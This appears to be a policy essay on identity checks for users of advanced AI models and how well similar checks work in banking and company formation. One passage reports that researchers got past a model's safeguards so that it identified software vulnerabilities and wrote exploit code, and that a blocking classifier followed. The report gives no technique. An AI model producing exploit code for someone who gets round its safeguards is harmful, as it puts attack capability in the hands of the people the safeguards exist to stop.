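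It is unclear who will have to do this. Anthropic says it may make the request when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Thariq Shihipar, speaking for Anthropic, said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for possible policy violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

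An Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 covers these checks for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. According to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it does not apply to the Team and Enterprise plans or to the developer platform. Consumers can refuse the checks, but Techzine found the consequences of refusing unclear.

Businesses come under separate agreements, but this does not exempt them from all checks. The current help page also has a procedure for organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address, a registration number and one person's ID. However, a ministry or an insurer would normally buy a commercial plan, and Anthropic has published less about when it checks ordinary commercial customers.

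Anthropic also uses the check to enforce its rules on location. It could ban an account after verification if the user had created it in an unsupported country, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Claude had many users in China, including large technology companies that got round the restrictions, Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced the checks, though the timing alone does not show that they were the cause. A passport would not establish whether a user is in an unsupported country, since many Chinese citizens live in countries where Anthropic sells access.

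### The Mythos Preview list

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These users should have been among the easiest for a supplier to know, because there were only a few dozen customers and Anthropic had chosen each one.

Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos but announced only 12, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One source told Axios that the NSA was among those not announced. Two sources said the agency was using the model, and one of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. The department, which oversees the NSA, was still arguing in court that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

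Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with Mythos, though most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for weaknesses. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. But the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

Anthropic therefore knew from its vetting who its customers were, but the public did not. The 12 published names gave a coverage of 30%. By the formula from the first section, an outsider who thought a particular bank was 20% likely to be in the programme would lower that only to about 15% after seeing that it was not on the list.

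The programme's membership became even less visible to the public as it grew. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. Anthropic did not list the new members. SecurityWeek named nine of them, about 6%, that had announced their own participation, including BT and Hitachi. Anthropic may have good reasons for not publishing a full list, since attackers could use it to choose whose employees to target.

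Anthropic chose the customers for its Mythos model carefully, but other people still got access. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. They got in partly because one of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

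The evidence for this was better than for most anonymous reports, because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. If that is true, the group did little harm, but it also avoided the activity that Anthropic had most reason to watch for.

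Anthropic said it was investigating the report. The statement suggests that it learned of the group from journalists, as Microsoft had about Unit 8200, though it may already have noticed the group itself. The public found out after two weeks, much sooner than in most of the earlier cases, and only because somebody who feared reprisal was willing to talk. Anthropic had vetted organisations, but such vetting does not cover every contractor whose work brings them near the model.

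### The order to bar foreign nationals

Anthropic received the government's order to cut off foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

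Anthropic's two-month-old identity check would not have helped much. It had reached only some users, and many of the documents it accepted do not state nationality. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most American states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A passport is better evidence, but someone with a French passport may also be American. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so it could not have collected and checked enough passports in an evening.

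Business accounts posed a different problem, because one account may serve thousands of employees and some requests come from software. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that foreign staff or contractors might reach the models indirectly, for example through a sales platform or a coding tool that sends prompts to Claude. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". A company in Ohio could therefore have had to restrict a Canadian engineer's access, even if Anthropic did not know that the engineer was using its models.

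The order ended on 30 June, and the published record suggests that new safeguards contributed more to this than identity checks did. The government had issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's protections. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

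In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company would look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to some new models and an advance look at its threat reports. None of these commitments mentions checking users' identity or nationality.

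Online rumours contradicted this, including one that Fable 5 had come back around 18 June with compulsory identity checks and limits by nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) found no support for this, and both models were still off four days later. Shihipar said the privacy policy changes had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had announced its work with Persona two months before the order, which supports his account.

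Anthropic could still have given private assurances. Lutnick said officials had reassessed the models' "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear what had changed the officials' minds. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* relays an anonymous claim that officials had feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos. Such a fear would have given them a reason to ask who Anthropic's users were, but nothing published shows that identity checks were part of the settlement.

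Having a list of customers did make a difference on 26 June, four days before the order ended, when Commerce let Mythos 5 return for "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic then began restoring it for an approved set of American organisations, while Fable 5's much larger and mostly unvetted public still had no access. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether foreign employees of those organisations could use Mythos 5.

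In the same week, OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. For a short time, officials therefore knew which outside organisations were supposed to have the newest models from both companies, which they could not have learned from any of the KYC measures then in force.

### Applying for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since replaced its invitations with an application process. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Security teams and life scientists have separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers for security work, all of which require an ID check and, for organisations, a business check.

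| Tier | Who can apply | Main additional requirements | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | A description of the security work and, for organisations, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of experience in testing systems by attacking them, and background checks on staff | 75 | Two weeks |
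| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, such as power grids, and a review carried out with the US government | 25 | None |

Anthropic tries to establish purpose here as well as identity. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with a third party, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A new front company would have trouble meeting these conditions, but an established firm that had agreed to work for a hidden client might meet them without difficulty.

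The programme also covers customers who buy through a cloud host. A company that uses Claude on Google Cloud or Microsoft's Foundry has to link its cloud account to an Anthropic account and apply from there, so for these models Anthropic learns the name of a customer whose contract is with another company. Approved customers normally have to let Anthropic retain their data too, although some with an existing exemption can avoid this.

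Anthropic knows less about the people who type the prompts. The ID check applies only to the person who submits the application, and the organisation can add colleagues afterwards without applying again. In the two higher tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application, and they count towards the limit. The organisation also attests that it runs background checks on its staff and controls the devices they use. These conditions should make unauthorised access like April's harder, though that may not be why Anthropic chose them. Anthropic still relies on the customer to know which employee is using the system.

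Security firms need separate approval before they use the programme's models for clients. Clients may receive finished work, but they cannot prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let clients do either. It also wants partners to build Mythos into security tools, so that more people without direct access to the model get what Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* calls the "defensive results".

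This arrangement limits who can use a dangerous tool but adds another kind of hidden beneficiary. A ministry that hired an approved firm to test its network would benefit from Mythos without appearing as a user. Anthropic asks such firms how the service runs and what customers receive, but its list of what to prepare does not include customers' names.

### Privacy and exclusion

Privacy advocates object first to the new records these checks create. Anthropic may collect templates of a user's facial geometry, which some state privacy laws may treat as biometric information. The Miami Herald points out that people can't reset their face after a breach the way they can a password, and that a government could subpoena the template.

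Anthropic replies that Persona holds and encrypts the images, and that Anthropic's staff look at them only when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. Persona's contract allows it to use the data only to verify users and prevent fraud. Anthropic says that it does not train models on the data or share them for marketing, and that it gives them to outsiders only when the law requires it.

These promises reduce the number of copies, but users still have to trust Persona, and they cannot tell for how long. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the help page did not give a retention period, and Anthropic's spokesperson did not tell TechCrunch when the documents would be deleted. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing.

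Persona was already controversial. Gioino (2026) reported that in February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files openly accessible on a server authorised for US government use. The files described 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*.

Persona answered that the domain had never had federal customers and held no customer data. Its chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said the company was not working with the Department of Homeland Security or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Biometric Update. The researcher celeste credited the company with fixing the exposure quickly but complained that the chief executive's first email did not address the researchers' 18 questions.

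The exposed files were code, not customers' records. They are good evidence of what Persona's software can do, but they do not show that Persona had compared any particular ChatGPT or Claude user with a watchlist. Some reports implied that it ran such comparisons routinely. The chat platform Discord, which had chosen Persona for age checks, dropped the plan after its users protested.

A check can also put people off using a service. Anthropic does not say exactly what causes it to flag an account, so a cautious user may avoid legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or computer security. Shihipar replied that few users would ever see a request. That is reassuring about how many faces Persona collects, but less reassuring for users who don't know which questions might get them flagged.

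Forrester, a research firm, expected some users to move to services without checks or to run models on their own machines, much as critics of the government's KYC proposals had predicted. It is unclear how many have left.

Other people want to comply but cannot. Neither company accepts expired documents or digital IDs, so refugees who have lost their papers and people whose only current ID is on their phone cannot pass the check. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

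Valid documents are sometimes not enough to pass verification. In *Organization could not be verified*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one customer wrote that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID had all failed. Another said they had tried twice with a valid ID before the system blocked further attempts. OpenAI had reset the process for at least one person in the discussion.

OpenAI currently lets nobody manually override a result, and it will not give further details about a decision. It notes that people who fail can keep using what they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers to review the case if the user fills in a form. People with no trouble seldom post on a help forum, so these complaints cannot show how often the checks fail. Neither company's help pages give a failure rate or list how many of the people turned away were who they claimed to be.

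## What customer checks achieve in other trades, and what they would miss in AI

Older trades offer better evidence of how often customer checks fail, because researchers have posed as customers and counted the answers.

### Anonymous companies by email

The largest of these tests concerned shell companies, which exist in law but have no real business. Most serve lawful purposes, but criminals also use them to hold money and property without appearing as the owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, requires governments to be able to find a company's beneficial owner. When the test began, around 2010, almost no public register held that information, so the rule depended on the firms that set up and sell companies.

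In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. Most of them also asked which identity documents the firm needed.

The researchers varied the other details at random. Some consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Some came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. Others came from countries associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

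A reply met the international standard only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. One firm told a consultant with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

Many firms never answered. If silence is counted as compliance with the rules, 8.4% of emails in the international sample led to an offer that required no identification, so a customer would need to send about 12 emails on average to get one. If every email had the same independent chance, someone who sent 25 would have an 89% chance of at least one such offer. A check that stops most attempts may therefore fail to stop a customer who keeps trying.

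Someone who wants a frontier model has fewer companies to try. If there were four suppliers and each failed to identify an evasive customer 10% of the time, the customer would still have about a 34% chance of getting past at least one of them. Cloud hosts and resellers would give the customer more places to try.

Banks and company agents are supposed to ask more of riskier customers, but the corruption profile made almost no difference. It led to an offer without identification 8.9% of the time, against 8.7% for the low-risk consultants. The terrorism profile led to such an offer less often, 5.4% of the time.

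The firm's location mattered more. A customer seeking an anonymous company would have to try about eight firms in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. In the separate American sample, only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified identification.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared these results with a second round from 2020 and 2021. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification had risen from 8.7% to 10%, demands for certified identification had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals had risen from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers had searched harder for firms the second time, and some of the original firms had closed, so this is weak evidence that compliance had declined, but better evidence that a decade of new rules had not greatly improved it.

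Some of those rules created public registers in which companies had to name their beneficial owners but did not have to provide proof. In the British register, someone had listed Jesus Christ as an owner, resident in "Heaven".

### Banks do little better

The same three researchers also tested whether banks, which have compliance departments and can lose their licences, are more careful than company agents. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they registered 12 real shell companies in places ranging from New Zealand to Pakistan. They then asked 5,000 banks, and 7,000 intermediary firms that arrange accounts, to open accounts for the companies.

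*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, although signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and more unanswered inquiries. Banks also paid little attention to how much money a company would bring in, even though stated revenues ranged from $500,000 to $30 million a year. Greed therefore does not explain the results very well, and the researchers suggest that banks mostly follow routines.

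ICIJ reported that about a third of the replies asking for more documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. A company could have satisfied those banks with a representative's passport. AI companies' business checks may also let a company pass without identifying its beneficial owner.

The experiment measured how banks answered enquiries, not whether they would have opened accounts. Some banks that sent encouraging replies would presumably have asked harder questions before accepting any money.

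### TD Bank

Banks also have to monitor their customers' accounts. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, mostly failed to do this, and in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate programme against money laundering.

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the American system for routine electronic payments. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, but senior executives insisted that the budget should not grow, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm".

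Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One deposited large amounts of cash into accounts in other people's names and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The employees did not identify the depositor in the legally required reports. A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell companies' accounts before the bank reported it. Five employees helped a third network by issuing dozens of cash-machine cards, which its members used to withdraw money in Colombia.

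TD Bank's compliance programme looked adequate on paper, so an overseer who asked only whether the bank had customer files would have been reassured. An overseer of an AI company would learn more by asking how much of its traffic the company examines, and which cloud hosts carry traffic that it doesn't examine at all.

TD Bank agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years. The penalty was the largest the Justice Department had ever imposed under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to the department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

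Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied American banks' suspicious activity reports, using the growth of shale gas in unrelated states to separate cause from coincidence. Banks more exposed to this growth filed fewer reports. The overall results suggest that criminal customers are concentrated at lax banks. If hidden users of AI also choose suppliers with lax checks, the average quality of suppliers' checks will overstate how many of those users the checks identify.

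### How much of the money anyone catches

Critics of banking rules often cite how little criminal money the authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities worldwide were seizing or freezing much less than 1% of illicit financial flows, according to UN News' *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009* (2011).

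European figures are slightly higher. Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union provisionally seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. Europol's 2025 assessment put confiscation at about 2%, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Keeping Europe safe means keeping up with corruption and financial crime threats* (2025).

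Each of these percentages is a poorly recorded amount of seizures divided by a guess at criminal revenue. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* acknowledges that most member states did not collect central statistics on what they seized. A report quoted in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* used estimates of criminal revenue from €92 billion to €188 billion, and that range alone moves the share seized from 4.4% to 2.2%.

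The 2% figure also doesn't measure the success rate of customer checks, because a bank can identify a customer correctly and report the account without the police ever opening a case. Interpol's *Critical measures needed to fight money laundering and terrorist financing* reports that assessments of countries in the FATF's network rated almost 80% of them low or moderate at recovering assets. Some of the failure must therefore lie with what governments do after the bank has finished. Still, the figures show that a large system of identity checks can exist for decades while criminals keep most of the money.

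### The American ownership register

A reliable official list would help suppliers find out who owns a company. The United States began building one in January 2024, when a rule took effect requiring tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN.

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the rule that exempted American companies, cites the bureau's earlier estimate that first-time reports would cost businesses $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion in each later year, and notes that most of these companies are legitimate small businesses. The Treasury Secretary concluded that reports from American companies would not be "highly useful" against crime. FinCEN had weighed the burden and the benefits differently under the previous administration, and the 2025 rule attributes the reassessment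 to the change of president.

In August 2026 the exemption became permanent, and FinCEN announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Some foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report their owners, but only those who are not American.

In February 2026, FinCEN also relaxed banks' separate duty to identify their customers' owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). A bank may now limit the check to a customer's first account, unless it learns something that casts doubt on the ownership information it has, or unless its own risk procedures call for another check.

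The loss of the register matters because agents in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to sell an untraceable company in the first experiment.

### The evidence in favour of checks

Defenders of KYC can point to the same experiments. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm offered to set up a company for Findley and colleagues without identification. Several countries that regulate company agents had nearly perfect records. Poorer countries also did better than rich ones, which suggests that the United States and Britain could have enforced the rule if they had wanted to.

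Written rules also seem to matter across a wider set of places. Findley and colleagues compared each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with the behaviour of its company agents and found that stricter laws went with better practice. This is only a correlation, and the laws statistically accounted for just about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions.

The experiment also tested the effect of mentioning enforcement. Some emails to American firms said that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, enforced disclosure rules. The share that led to an offer without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning the FATF and possible penalties to firms elsewhere had no clear effect, perhaps because few expected an international body to pursue them.

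Fewer firms answered the emails that mentioned the IRS. Among the firms that did answer, the share that asked for no identification hardly changed, at 41% without the mention and 38% with it. The mention apparently made some firms ignore the customer, which still kept the customer from getting a company but left no record of who had asked.

The other main argument for KYC is that it creates records. A firm that keeps a certified copy of a passport can give it to the police years later, which may be valuable even if the firm never suspected anything. An AI supplier's customer file could serve the same purpose after a cyberattack, but only if it named the right person, which the records in the largest TD Bank scheme did not.

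Deterrence is harder to assess. Nobody can count the criminals who never applied for an account because they expected questions, and an experiment with invented customers cannot find them. The critics' recovery rates therefore leave out any deterrent effect, and the defenders cannot show how large it is.

### Which hidden users a KYC rule would identify

In AI, a KYC rule would work best on organisations that buy from a supplier under their own names. The table assumes that suppliers carry out the checks properly.

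| Hidden user | Would a KYC rule identify them? |
|---|---|
| Company or public agency that buys directly | Yes, to the supplier |
| Employee with a private account | The supplier would learn the person's name, but perhaps not the employer's |
| Company that buys through a front company | Only if the supplier finds the beneficial owner |
| Client of an integrator or authorised reseller | Only if the middleman must identify clients and share the result |
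| Customer of an unofficial reseller | Seldom, since the supplier sees only the reseller's accounts |
| State body with a secret contract | To the supplier, but perhaps to nobody else |
| Organisation that runs an open-weight model itself | No |

For the direct buyers, the rule would mostly add confidence and a common standard, since suppliers already have their names and bills.

Verifying who holds a private account does not reveal whether they use it on behalf of an employer. A passport check would have identified the staff in Everett who used the free version of ChatGPT, but it would not have shown the city that they were using it for work.

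Requiring resellers to check their customers would cover many more users. The requirement would work best on integrators and authorised resellers, which could lose their contracts if they ignored it. Unofficial resellers already break suppliers' terms and replace the accounts that suppliers close, so they probably wouldn't collect passports even if a new rule required it.

A KYC law might exempt military and intelligence customers, as the American rules on public inventories of AI already do. Their suppliers would still know who they were, but a civilian regulator might not. A foreign agency could hide behind a front company, as money launderers do, and the shell company experiments suggest that it would have little trouble finding one.

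Open-weight models are the largest gap in customer checks. Ansari notes that developers can now compress abilities that once required a cloud data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. The survey includes the arguments that capable open-weight models have made cloud controls partly obsolete, and that restricting access to these models without also governing hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

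Customer checks would also miss large organisations that train models on their own chips, because a company is not its own customer. Egan and Heim suggest that a future scheme might require big technology companies to keep records of their internal computing, but they leave the details to further research.

### Counting models that nobody sells

Users of open-weight models are hard even to count. A researcher can scan the internet for servers that respond the way model-hosting software does, but the scan finds only machines that accept outside connections, often because somebody configured them carelessly. It misses models behind a company's firewall or on an air-gapped network.

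Counting servers does not show how many users there are either. An address may belong to one hobbyist or to a ministry with a thousand staff, and if the machine sits in a rented data centre, the address identifies the data centre's owner. Download figures can overstate or understate use, because one organisation may download a model many times while another copies a single download to hundreds of machines. An overseer can therefore use scans to establish a minimum number of exposed machines, but not to work out what share of hidden users a KYC rule would miss.

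How much this matters depends on what users lose by using a model some months behind the frontier. A few months may be decisive for someone who needs the latest abilities to find software flaws, but such a model is probably good enough for translation, summaries or propaganda. The organisation behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi reportedly used open-weight models.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100 organisations use advanced AI without telling the public. Suppliers' checks identify 90% of those that buy directly. If resellers and integrators must also check their clients, they identify 60% of them. Nobody identifies the organisations that run open-weight models themselves.

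| Situation | Buy directly | Buy through a middleman | Run open-weight models | Coverage if only suppliers check | Coverage if middlemen check too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 20 | 10 | 63% | 75% |
| More resale | 50 | 40 | 10 | 45% | 69% |
| More open-weight use | 50 | 20 | 30 | 45% | 57% |
| More of both | 30 | 40 | 30 | 27% | 51% |

At the starting point, suppliers identify 63 organisations and middlemen another 12. When 20 direct buyers switch to resellers, coverage under the wider rule falls by six points, because somebody still checks most of them. When the same 20 switch to open-weight models instead, it falls by 18 points. In the last two rows, even perfect checks by everyone who sells access could identify at most 70 of the 100 organisations.

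The change matters most when an overseer treats a missing name as evidence that an organisation is not a user. Suppose an organisation had a 50% chance of being a user before the checks. If no check identifies it, that chance falls to 20% at the starting point but only to 33% in the last row.

Official statistics could miss this deterioration if the regulator counted only users of commercial models. Coverage would be 75 out of 90 (83%) at the starting point and 57 out of 70 (81%) after the shift to open-weight models in the third row. The regulator would report almost no change, although the number of organisations it could not see at all had tripled.

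The rule might also cause some of the movement. If a fifth of the direct buyers at the starting point responded to the checks by running their own models, total coverage would drop from 75% to about 62%. The organisations with the most to lose from being identified are the most likely to switch.
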